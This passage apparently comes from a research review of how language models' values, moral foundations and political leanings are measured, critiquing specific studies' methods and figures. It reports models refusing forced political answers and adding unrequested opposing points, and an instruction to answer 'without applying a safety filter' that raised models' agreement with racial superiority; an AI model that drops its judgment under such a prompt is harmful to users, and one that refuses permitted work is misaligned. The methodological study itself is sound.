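The largest study in this area, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used the World Values Survey rather than a Schwartz questionnaire. It put 242 questions from the survey to 106 models, 23 closed (available only through their developers) and 83 open. Each question was asked in 625 imagined situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. That makes 151,250 queries per model. The paper reports a total of 31.8 million, about twice what this design requires, perhaps because models answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning.

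To turn the answers into Schwartz scores, Zhang and colleagues had five language models label each question with the values it expresses, out of the ten, and kept the labels that a majority chose. They converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1 and averaged the numbers for each value. They scored about 95,000 human respondents the same way, so each person and each model is a point in a ten-dimensional space.

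Most models were further from even the closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. Those two countries were 0.484 apart, on a measure that combines the distance between two groups' averages with differences in how their members are spread. About 92% of the squared distance between the models and their closest country came from the averages. Eleven of 21 representative models also varied less across the 625 situations than the people of any country varied among themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization" and attribute it to training that rewards idealised, positive answers.

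The narrow spread is weak evidence for this, because it compares one model in many situations with many different people. A person who answered the survey 625 times would presumably also vary less than a country does. The models don't all share one position either, since their distance from the average person ranged from 0.41 for a small Hunyuan model to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study's most unusual human group makes up about a tenth of respondents, and six of the models in the main table, including Claude Opus 4.6, were closer to the average person than the average member of that group was. A model outside the range of countries can therefore still be within the range of individual people.

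Response style could also explain much of the distance, because Zhang and colleagues don't describe centring the scores. A model that scored 0.31 higher than the average person on all ten values would have the same priorities as that person, but its distance from them would be 0.31 × √10, or 0.98, close to the closed models' average of 0.984. Response style can't explain all of the distance, because the models rank the values differently from people, but without centred scores we can't tell how much it explains.

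### Why stimulation comes first

Nine of the twelve closed models in the study's main table, including GPT-5, score highest on stimulation. Only one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has benevolence in its top three. These results are very different from those of the direct surveys, where the three models Segerer tested rated self-transcendence well above openness, the group of values that includes stimulation.

The conversion from survey questions to Schwartz values could produce this result by itself. To illustrate their labelling, Zhang and colleagues use a question that asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. Most people would probably link it to benevolence, but all five annotating models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. An assistant that calls friends "very important" therefore gets the maximum of 1.00 toward two conflicting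 values and nothing toward benevolence. Zhang and colleagues treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but language models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake, and the paper doesn't describe any check of the labels by people.

One odd label among 242 questions would be weak evidence against the method, but it also gives strange results for humans, whose priorities are known from direct surveys. It ranks power second among the ten values for the average respondent, while people who fill in Schwartz's own questionnaires consistently put it near the bottom. If the conversion is this inaccurate for people, its results for models can't be trusted either.

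The stimulation score also seems to depend on very few questions. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how far prompts and further training moved the scores of two small models. Every change in stimulation is a multiple of 0.125, and every change in power is a multiple of about one sixth. Averages over dozens of questions would change in smaller steps, so each of these scores seems to come from about two questions, at least in that experiment. Scores based on fewer questions are less stable, which would also explain why stimulation and power were among the values that shifted most with the imagined situation, while universalism and benevolence barely moved. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute that difference to the structure of the circle.

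The friends question, the human ranking and the step sizes all make it more likely that the conversion created the models' apparent preference for stimulation than that direct questionnaires missed a real one. They don't prove this, and the models might really give more adventurous answers than people do.

### Do the models have values?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have an intrinsic value system, which they define as a "latent and stable preference structure" behind a model's judgments in different contexts. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that survey answers follow patterns that differ between models and change with training. In the open model families, for example, instruction tuning moved the scores in different directions for different families.

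The evidence for stability is less convincing. Prompts about social norms significantly changed eight of the ten value scores, and a prompt aimed at power raised the power score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, from 0.44 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues reply that the answers fluctuate around a fixed core that resists correction. They introduce this idea with an experiment in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong guess about which emoji belonged to a tweet, but that doesn't show that a model has stable values.

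*Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, a study of ethical dilemmas in primary care, uses the same theory but makes a weaker claim. It refers to "value-like constructs" and treats Schwartz's theory as an analogy for comparing models with people. That wording fits the present evidence better. Supporting the stronger claim would require scores that agree across instruments. A simple first test would be to give the same 106 models the PVQ-RR and check whether those with the highest stimulation scores also rate the thrill-seeking portraits highly.

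## Moral foundations questionnaires

Moral foundations questionnaires measure which considerations a respondent uses to judge right and wrong. They are narrower than Schwartz's surveys, which cover anything a person might find important, including pleasure and excitement.

Moral foundations questionnaires are based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. According to the theory, people make moral judgments through several separate kinds of quick intuition, which evolved for different purposes and which cultures develop to different degrees. The original five foundations are care (protecting others from harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity (also called sanctity). Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations, and the other three are called the binding foundations. In 2009,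 Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported that American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more equally.

Some psychologists favor a rival to moral foundations theory called dyadic morality, in which moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm. Under this theory, a person who condemns disloyalty does so because she thinks it harms someone.

### Three instruments

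| Instrument | Items | What the respondent rates | Foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) | 30 | Relevance of a consideration, or agreement with a statement, 0 to 5 | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity |
| MFQ-2 | 36 | How well a statement describes the respondent, 1 to 5 | Care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes | Over 100 | How wrong an action is, 0 to 4 | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity, liberty |

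In half of the MFQ-30, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to deciding what is right or wrong. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) reprints items from this half, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the other half, respondents rate their agreement with moral statements. Each foundation has three items in each half, and its score is the average of the six ratings. If a model rates the three care considerations 5, 4 and 4 and the three care statements 5, 3 and 3, its care score is 24/6 = 4. The average can hide a difference between the halves. For example, a model that rates authority as extremely relevant but disagrees with every statement in its favour gets a middling score.

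Atari and colleagues published the MFQ-2 in 2023, after critics objected that the first version suited Western respondents best and treated fairness too simply. The new version divides fairness into equality (everyone should have about the same) and proportionality (people should get what they earn). *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) describes the MFQ-2's six dimensions as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, but its scoring key uses the dimensions listed in the table.

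Agreeing with any of the 36 items of the MFQ-2 raises the score for that item's foundation, so a model with a habit of agreeing will score higher on all six. Comparing its answers on equality and proportionality gives a partial check. A model shows signs of this habit if it gives high ratings both to sharing rewards equally even if some people worked harder and to a higher standard of living for those who work hard.

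Each of the vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, describes one violation in a single sentence. Some describe only a breach of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, and a model that condemns these too probably judges everything harshly.

### From conservative to liberal profiles

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-30 to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each question 50 times, in separate prompts, and kept the most common answer. To compare a model with a group of people, they added up the absolute differences between their scores on the five moral foundations.

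Most of the models scored closest to conservatives. DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, was 1.23 away from conservative online volunteers, or about a quarter of a point per foundation, and 4.03 away from liberal ones. Its scores for the five foundations were fairly similar to each other, as conservatives' scores are. But any model that gives similar ratings to everything will show the same pattern, whatever its politics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' opinion surveys had a similar problem. Some of the matches were also nearly ties. For example, PaLM was 0.90 away from Korean conservatives and 0.93 away from Korean moderates.

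The scores changed fairly little when Abdulhai and colleagues put random dialogue from books before the questions, though care and authority varied more than fairness and loyalty. To look for a link with behaviour, they found a prompt for each foundation that raised DaVinci2's score on it, then used that prompt when asking the model to donate to the charity Save the Children. The model gave $145 on average with the loyalty prompt, "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", $88 with "You do not like to cause harm", and $93 with no such prompt.

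Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that foundation scores correlate with behaviour. However, the prompt could have changed the scores and the donations separately. A model that has just read about sacrificing itself may give generously for reasons unrelated to loyalty. It would also be odd if caring more about harm made anyone less generous to a children's charity.

Newer models have a different profile. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked 15 models each MFQ-30 item ten times. The average scores were 4.41 for fairness and 4.11 for care, but 2.55 for authority, 2.53 for loyalty and 1.95 for purity. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern among liberals. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, was an exception, with all five scores between 3.1 and 4.0.

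Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, with a standard error of zero on all three. Either it rated every item in these groups 2, or it gave usable ratings to very few of them. If it mostly declined to answer, the 2.00 on care isn't evidence that it cares less about harm than other models do.

### Models compared with Americans

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used the vignettes instead. Kirgis had 21 models from six companies rate 116 of the vignettes and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample.

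Raw averages would be misleading because people find some kinds of vignette worse than others. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) lists average human ratings of 3.7 for a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike and 2.8 for an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. Kirgis therefore subtracted the average human rating from the model's rating for each vignette, and averaged these differences within each foundation. If a model rated the ambassador vignette 1.8, the difference would be −1.0, which would be included in the average for loyalty.

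On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly, but he didn't test this. Within each company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

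Models from the same company also gave similar ratings. Part of this similarity could come from the scoring. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis computed ratings from the probabilities of the three most likely answers, and for the others he averaged ten written answers. The effect is probably small, since the three most likely answers usually cover nearly all of the probability.

Kirgis also checked whether the foundations correlate in models as they do in people. Models that were strict about loyalty tended to be strict about authority and sanctity too, as the theory predicts. But strictness about care correlated more with strictness about authority and sanctity than with strictness about fairness. He attributes this to all companies trying to prevent toxic output, whatever else they train for. Models from the same company resemble each other, so the 21 models are not fully independent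 cases, which makes the correlations less certain.

### Eight languages and nineteen countries

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MistralNeMo in eight languages, 100 times per language. Aksoy compared the scores in English, French, Spanish and Russian with those in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. Llama and MistralNeMo scored higher on all six foundations in the first group. Llama's average for care, for example, was 4.04 in the first group and 3.59 in the second.

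Aksoy suggests that the models may have absorbed different moral norms, or that their training data covers the second group less well. A simpler possibility is that they give higher ratings in some languages whatever the statement. Llama's average over all six foundations was 3.26 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. Centring removes this gap of 0.45 and, with it, Llama's whole difference in care, but about half of MistralNeMo's difference in care remains. The instruction not to write "any negative sentences" about the subject of a statement may have added to the problem by encouraging agreement more in some languages than in others.

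GPT-4o-mini's results are harder to explain in this way. It scored higher on care in the first group (4.64 against 4.27) but higher on equality in the second (3.08 against 2.59), so its priorities seem to change with the language.

Aksoy compared the models' answers with those of people who had answered in the same language. The two GPT models generally came closest to the human answers. The match was most consistent in English and worst in Arabic and Japanese.

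Münker tested whether models can reproduce the moral profiles of particular countries. He gave the MFQ-2 to six open models, named one of 19 countries in the prompt, and collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and country. He concluded that the models understate cultural differences and represent Western countries better than others.

The numbers support only part of this. The smaller Qwen model came closest to the human answers, with an average distance of 0.82, and the smaller Mistral was furthest away, at 3.49. The six models together were furthest from the human answers for Japan, at 2.97. But seven of the 114 distances are above 4, the largest possible difference between two averages on a scale from 1 to 5. The distances may still rank the models correctly, but their size is hard to interpret.

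Münker also writes that the answers were often statistically indistinguishable from one country to the next, but his table shows this only for the smaller Mistral. In the other five models, the country made a statistically significant difference on at least 21 of the 36 items. Such a difference can still be much smaller than the real difference between two nations, or go in the wrong direction.

### Moral robustness and susceptibility

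Costa and colleagues measured how much a model's answers change when it plays a persona. They had each model answer the MFQ-30 as 100 different personas, ten times per question, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. They then separated the variation between personas from the variation between repeated answers by the same persona.

*Moral robustness* is how steady the answers are when the persona and the question stay the same. If σ(p,q) is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that persona p gives to question q, then

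R = 1 / (average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions)

*Moral susceptibility* is how far the answers move from one persona to another. If μ(p,q) is the average of those ten ratings, then

τ(q) = standard deviation of μ(p,q) across personas

S = average of τ(q) over the 30 questions

If a soldier persona always rates a loyalty item 5 and a hermit persona always rates it 1, then σ is 0 and τ is 2 for these two personas. The model is consistent within each persona but highly susceptible to the choice of persona.

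| Family | Models | Robustness (R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's R of 108 means an average standard deviation of about 0.009. This would happen if one answer in ten differed by a point from the rest in about one of every 34 combinations of persona and question, and answers did not vary within the other combinations. Grok 4's average is about 0.3, which would happen if nearly every combination had one such differing answer.

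The families differ far less in susceptibility, and their ranges overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most susceptible model, and GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Scout were nearly tied for least. Personas could also affect scores more than the choice of model did. Without a persona, the 15 models' authority scores ranged from 1.60 to 3.20, while their average was 4.58 with one persona and 1.64 with another.

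Costa and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to training after the initial text-prediction stage, because model family explains 96% of the variation in the logarithm of R while size has no clear effect. They attribute susceptibility mainly to the text-prediction stage, since all developers use similar text. Both explanations are plausible, but models in one family share much more than their later training, and most of the families in the study have only two members.

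It is also unclear how much robustness has to do with morality in particular. Costa and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1 and note that R grows without limit as temperature approaches zero. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one rating will score high, and it might score just as high on questions about food. A comparison with non-moral questions would settle this. A high R also doesn't show that the ratings would stay the same if the prompt were reworded, since the prompt never changes within a persona.

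High susceptibility isn't necessarily a fault either, because a model should answer differently when it plays a soldier than when it plays a hermit. It becomes a problem when somebody uses a persona to get a model to abandon a judgment it should keep.

### Abstract principles and concrete cases

People who rate authority as highly relevant also tend to judge specific acts of disobedience harshly. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models show the same agreement between principle and judgment. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and judged concrete violations described in 68 vignettes. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 didn't give valid results. Both GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each instrument, but their abstract answers contradicted their judgments of the vignettes, which the paper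 calls hypocrisy.

I would hesitate to call even a person a hypocrite because their answers on two forms conflicted, and for a model there is a more ordinary explanation. The act in a vignette can be wrong for several reasons. In one authority vignette, a woman spray-paints graffiti on the steps of a courthouse. A model that cares nothing for authority could still condemn her because somebody has to clean the steps, so its low authority score and harsh judgment would only appear to contradict each other.

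There seems to be no direct replication of Nunes and colleagues' study with newer models. Two later studies broadly agree with each other, as care and fairness ranked above the binding foundations in both Costa and colleagues' questionnaire scores and Kirgis's vignette ratings. GPT-4.1, which was in both studies, had the lowest loyalty score of the 15 models on the questionnaire, and OpenAI's models were the most lenient about disloyalty in the vignettes. But this is a similarity between groups of models, whereas Nunes and colleagues studied whether each model was consistent with itself.

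Vignettes may also make moral judgment too easy. In two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025), described in MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models generally did better than people without expertise on standard ethical vignettes. But several did significantly worse than people on new cases that mixed the morally relevant facts with many irrelevant ones. The moral foundations vignettes contain little besides the violation, so a model's ratings of them may not predict whether it would identify a violation in a long message from a user.

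### Moral foundations inside the model

All of these results come from a model's answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in seven base models and the seven assistants made from them.

They began with the vignettes and had another model write more, which people then checked, until there were about 200 scenarios per foundation. To find a direction for loyalty, they averaged a model's activations over the loyalty scenarios and subtracted the average over contrasting ones:

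v(loyalty) = average activation for loyalty scenarios − average activation for contrast scenarios

Yu and colleagues scaled v to length 1 and measured how far the activations for a new text extend in that direction. They tested this on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts about its foundation from others better than chance, though only slightly in the weakest cases. They reported each direction at the layer where it worked best, which makes the results look somewhat better. Instruction tuning strengthened some of these existing directions and weakened others.

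They also added a multiple of v to the activations while a model answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose nearly linearly as they added more of its direction, and fell when they subtracted it. Answers to Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire and to a question about political ideology also shifted.

This is good evidence that models distinguish the foundations internally and that the distinction can affect their answers. Yu and colleagues go further and describe the work as an account of how moral values are anchored in a model. But a model can recognise a value without holding it. It has to recognise disloyalty to predict the next words of a spy novel, whether its later training made it value loyalty or ignore it.

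How strongly a model represents a moral foundation is also a poor guide to how much weight the model gives it. In the base models, authority was the most strongly represented of the five foundations, ahead of care, but in Costa and colleagues' questionnaires it scored more than a point and a half below care. Although the two studies used different models, we would expect this contrast if recognising a foundation is separate from giving it weight.

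The steering experiment comes closer to showing how much a direction matters to a model's answers, because it changes them. But a direction that changes a score when researchers steer along it may contribute little when the model runs normally. The experiment also measured only questionnaire ratings. A better test would remove the loyalty direction from an assistant and check whether its advice changes for someone choosing between a better job and living near her parents.

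## Political orientation tests

Political orientation tests measure political views directly, unlike moral foundations questionnaires, whose scores relate to politics only because liberals and conservatives tend to have different profiles. The tests present statements about taxes, crime, religion and similar subjects, and the answers place the respondent on a political map. Researchers give these tests to language models mainly because they worry that politically slanted chatbots could influence their many users.

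### The Political Compass Test

Many of these studies use the Political Compass Test, a website from 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". For each one, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). A respondent with two negative scores is in the "libertarian left" quadrant.

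The website's owners don't publish the scoring rule, but anyone can submit answers and see the result. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 complete sets of random answers and used the scores to work out how much each answer counts. They fitted the rule to 322 of the sets and tested it on the other 50, where its typical error was about 0.003 points.

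In the reconstructed rule, 18 propositions count toward the economic score and 43 toward the social score. One proposition, about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, counts toward neither. Both scales are 20 points long, so economic propositions count for more. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social proposition moves the social score by 0.47.

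A model that scores −2.0 on both axes can move from the left to the right of the map if a small change in the prompt reverses three of its 62 answers. If three economic answers change from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", each time in the right-wing direction, its economic score rises by 3 × 1.11, or 3.33, to +1.33. Three such changes on social propositions would raise its social score by only 1.41, to −0.59, and it would take five to move the model to the authoritarian side.

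The economic score is also noisier than the social score. A respondent who answers at random averages zero on both axes over many attempts, but on a single attempt typically scores about 2.0 points from zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis.

When a study reports that a model is "left of centre", it means left of zero, the midpoint of the test's own scale. As Debevc and colleagues point out, there is no reason to assume that this midpoint matches average opinion in any country, and the propositions seem to have changed little since 2001.

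### Assistants on the left, base models in the middle

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) gave the Political Compass, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test to 20 assistants and six base models. Each model took each test ten times. He put every question in a separate prompt, varied the surrounding instructions at random, and averaged the results. The assistants scored left of centre on both axes on average, while the base models scored close to the centre. For contrast, he also tested two models that had received extra training on left-wing or right-wing text. Both scored on the side their training would suggest, so the tests can detect a strong lean in either direction.

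Rozado also measured political lean in three ways that don't involve choosing an option:

- He compared the models' writing with speeches in the US Congress. He first found 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 with the opposite pattern, such as "balanced budget". He then calculated which party's use of these phrases was closer to the model's.
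- He asked for policy recommendations on 27 topics and had GPT-4o-mini label each one left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- He asked for commentary on 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and had GPT-4o-mini label its tone toward each person as negative, neutral or positive.

Like the tests, all three methods showed that assistants lean left, but they also showed a mild left lean in base models, where the tests showed almost none. Rozado suggests that this lean doesn't appear in the tests because base models often answer the questions incoherently, even after seeing example questions with answers. Incoherent answers largely cancel out, which pulls the score toward zero whatever the model's lean. A base model writing about housing policy doesn't have to follow a test format, so a mild lean is more likely to show.

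Debevc and colleagues found a clear case of this cancellation in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Google model they tested. It scored near the centre only because 50% of its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, the share expected by chance. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the share was about 70% on both axes. A score near zero can therefore come from a moderate model or from one whose answers barely depend on the propositions.

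The other methods could also be wrong about base models. Rozado notes that phrases favoured by Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. If so, a model with no lean would look slightly Democratic. His right-wing model used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, which fits this explanation. Differences in how common the phrases are can't explain the policy and tone results, but those results depend on what GPT-4o-mini classifies as left-leaning rather than centrist.

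Rozado combined all four measures into a single ranking of the assistants, in which Gemma 1.1 2B was the least biased. It is one of the smallest models ranked, so I would not give this result much weight.

### The case against forcing an answer

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) raise the main objection to these tests. They found 12 earlier papers that gave the Political Compass to language models. Ten used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four options, and none had shown that its results would hold if the wording changed.

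Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options without requiring them to choose one. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant, a Mistral model, failed to give one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95%, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides.

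They then tried increasingly forceful demands, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied. Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences, and GPT-4 almost never complied.

Researchers can learn something about a model by forcing it to take a side, as long as its answers are stable. A voter who dislikes both candidates still tells us something about herself when she has to choose, provided she would make the same choice next week. Röttger and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that researchers can't draw conclusions about a model from forced answers.

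Many answers changed with the wording of the question. The researchers took the two models that gave the most valid answers, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and asked each question in ten ways that meant the same thing. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under some wordings and disagreed with them under others. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its scores were (−1.5, −1.9) when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion. For both models, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map for 2020.

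Answers changed again when the models wrote freely, for example in a blog post, even though the prompt still required a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in the written one. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

This one-way pattern makes it hard to tell a change of politics from a general tendency to disagree. Most of the changes on social propositions (85% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Mistral) moved the model toward the libertarian side. But according to Debevc and colleagues, agreement counts in one direction on 31 of the social propositions and in the other on 12. They calculate that a model that strongly disagrees with every proposition gets a social score of +4.36, which is authoritarian. This is hard to reconcile with the libertarian drift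 that Röttger and colleagues observed, and one of the papers may have a sign reversed. Either way, disagreement alone can move the social score by several points.

### Fine-tuning, language and reasoning

Further training can also change a model's scores, even if the new training text is not political. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four small open models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral, and collected almost 2,700 test results. Prompt wording and further training had significant effects on scores, while technical settings such as temperature made little difference. The neutral datasets shifted scores about as often as the political ones. The 8 Values test gave similar results.

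Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and question whether such tests are valid for models. The comparison is a good one, but they mainly counted how many shifts were statistically significant, which doesn't show how large the shifts were or whether they went in the same direction. In one of the four kinds of task, political text moved Gemma's social score far more clearly than neutral text did. Their results show that training on neutral text can move a score, but not whether training on political text moves it further.

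Debevc and colleagues tested eight assistants from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other details. On average, most of the models leaned toward the libertarian left. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is less than the effect of switching one typical economic answer from one extreme to the other. The size of the shift did not simply depend on how widely used each of the 14 languages was. Slovenian and Persian, for instance, could shift scores about as much as French or German. The researchers conclude that the models apply much the same politics in every language, with some drift from translation. However, the prompts varied the language without ever telling a model which country the user came from.

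Reasoning before answering seems to affect scores more. Qwen models scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian when they reasoned at length and wrote a reply before choosing an option than when the researchers read the option probabilities directly. That comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

An instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a particularly worrying effect. In the written-answer version, it raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a scale that spans three steps. It also raised agreement with the claim that astrology accurately explains many things. The instruction seems to have made the models more willing to agree with any statement, and a political score alone doesn't show whether this happened or their politics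 changed.

### Political personas

A persona prompt can move a model's scores across most of the test's range. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire economics, and −7.42 as a Marxist. The smallest models' scores hardly changed. A default score therefore describes only how a model answers without an assigned role.

Telling a model to be a centrist mostly made its answers milder. The largest Gemma model chose one of the two "strongly" options on about 60% of propositions by default, but on about a quarter when told to be a centrist. The direction of its answers hardly changed. About 70% of its social answers still leaned libertarian, and 64% of its economic answers leaned left, down from 71%.

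The models had the most trouble playing someone on the authoritarian left. With the 1B model excluded, 74% of their economic answers pointed left, as requested, but only 48% of their social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, which is slightly below chance. The models almost always gave an answer, so refusals don't explain this. In one reply, the largest Gemma model rejected racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity.

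That seems to me a reasonable way to play the role, since left-wing authoritarianism doesn't require racism. The test counts it as a failure because racial superiority is one of the propositions it uses to measure authoritarianism. Debevc and colleagues mention this kind of mismatch as one possible cause, alongside gaps in the training text and effects of safety training, but their experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

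### Does the direction hold?

People who still use these tests can reply that models lean in the same direction even when their scores change. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this reason for using the Political Compass, citing an earlier study by Rozado that found a consistent direction across several tests. Even in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings.

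Political tests share a format, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a model's leanings than agreement with results from other formats. A model that is more willing to endorse statements that sound kind or tolerant will lean the same way on all of the tests. Rozado also found that assistants lean left on three writing-based measures. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics.

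Together, these results make it quite likely that the assistants of 2023 to 2025 lean left. They don't support giving a model precise coordinates or ranking two models that are a point or two apart.

Even if a test reliably shows which way a chatbot leans, it doesn't settle what people usually want to know about the chatbot's politics. They may want to know whether it takes a position when nobody asks for one, whether it helps people on opposite sides equally well, or whether its answers match the public's. Suppose a model nearly always favours the minimum wage when a user asks for a blog post about it without mentioning a side, but writes equally good essays for and against when users request them. It would have a default position and still treat both sides alike. Whether it matched the public would depend on what the public thinks about the minimum wage.

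### Positions on what users write about

*IssueBench* tests models for default positions by giving them writing requests about political issues, phrased the way real users phrase them. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of chatbot conversations. They removed the original issue from each request but kept the user's phrasing, including spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining each version of each issue with each request gives about 2.49 million prompts.

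The experiments used 1,000 of the writing requests and collected five replies to each prompt from each of eight models. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled every reply, including its own, on a scale from entirely positive about the issue to entirely negative. On a sample that people had also labelled, it almost never labelled a positive text as negative or a negative one as positive. A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its replies to the neutral version received the same label.

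Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212, and 69 of those stances were neutral. Some of its non-neutral stances are uncontroversial, since few people would want an assistant to write neutrally about domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote positively about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans, while it stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

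Users could usually override the default. GPT-4o-mini's replies were consistently positive on 167 issues when the prompt asked for a positive text, and consistently negative on 197 when it asked for a negative one. On many issues, though, the model added unrequested points for the other side. The more positively it wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to get an entirely negative text.

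The models were very similar, even across companies. The clearest exceptions concerned China. The largest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly wrote positively about China's political system, while the other models were more negative. The similarity between models makes their default stance more important, because users who switch to another chatbot may not get a different one.

### Equal treatment of opposing requests

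Two developers have published evaluations of how their models handle politically slanted requests. Each chose the criteria and used one of its own models as the main grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking graded the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias.

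The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 in the worst case, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions caused little bias. Charged ones caused more, especially liberal ones. The difference between charged liberal and charged conservative questions is hard to interpret because they aren't mirror images. On family values, for example, the user accuses conservatives of stripping women of rights in the charged liberal question, and asks why young women have been "brainwashed" into thinking that children are a curse in the charged conservative one.

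OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. The total includes replies on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would equal 1% of the political ones.

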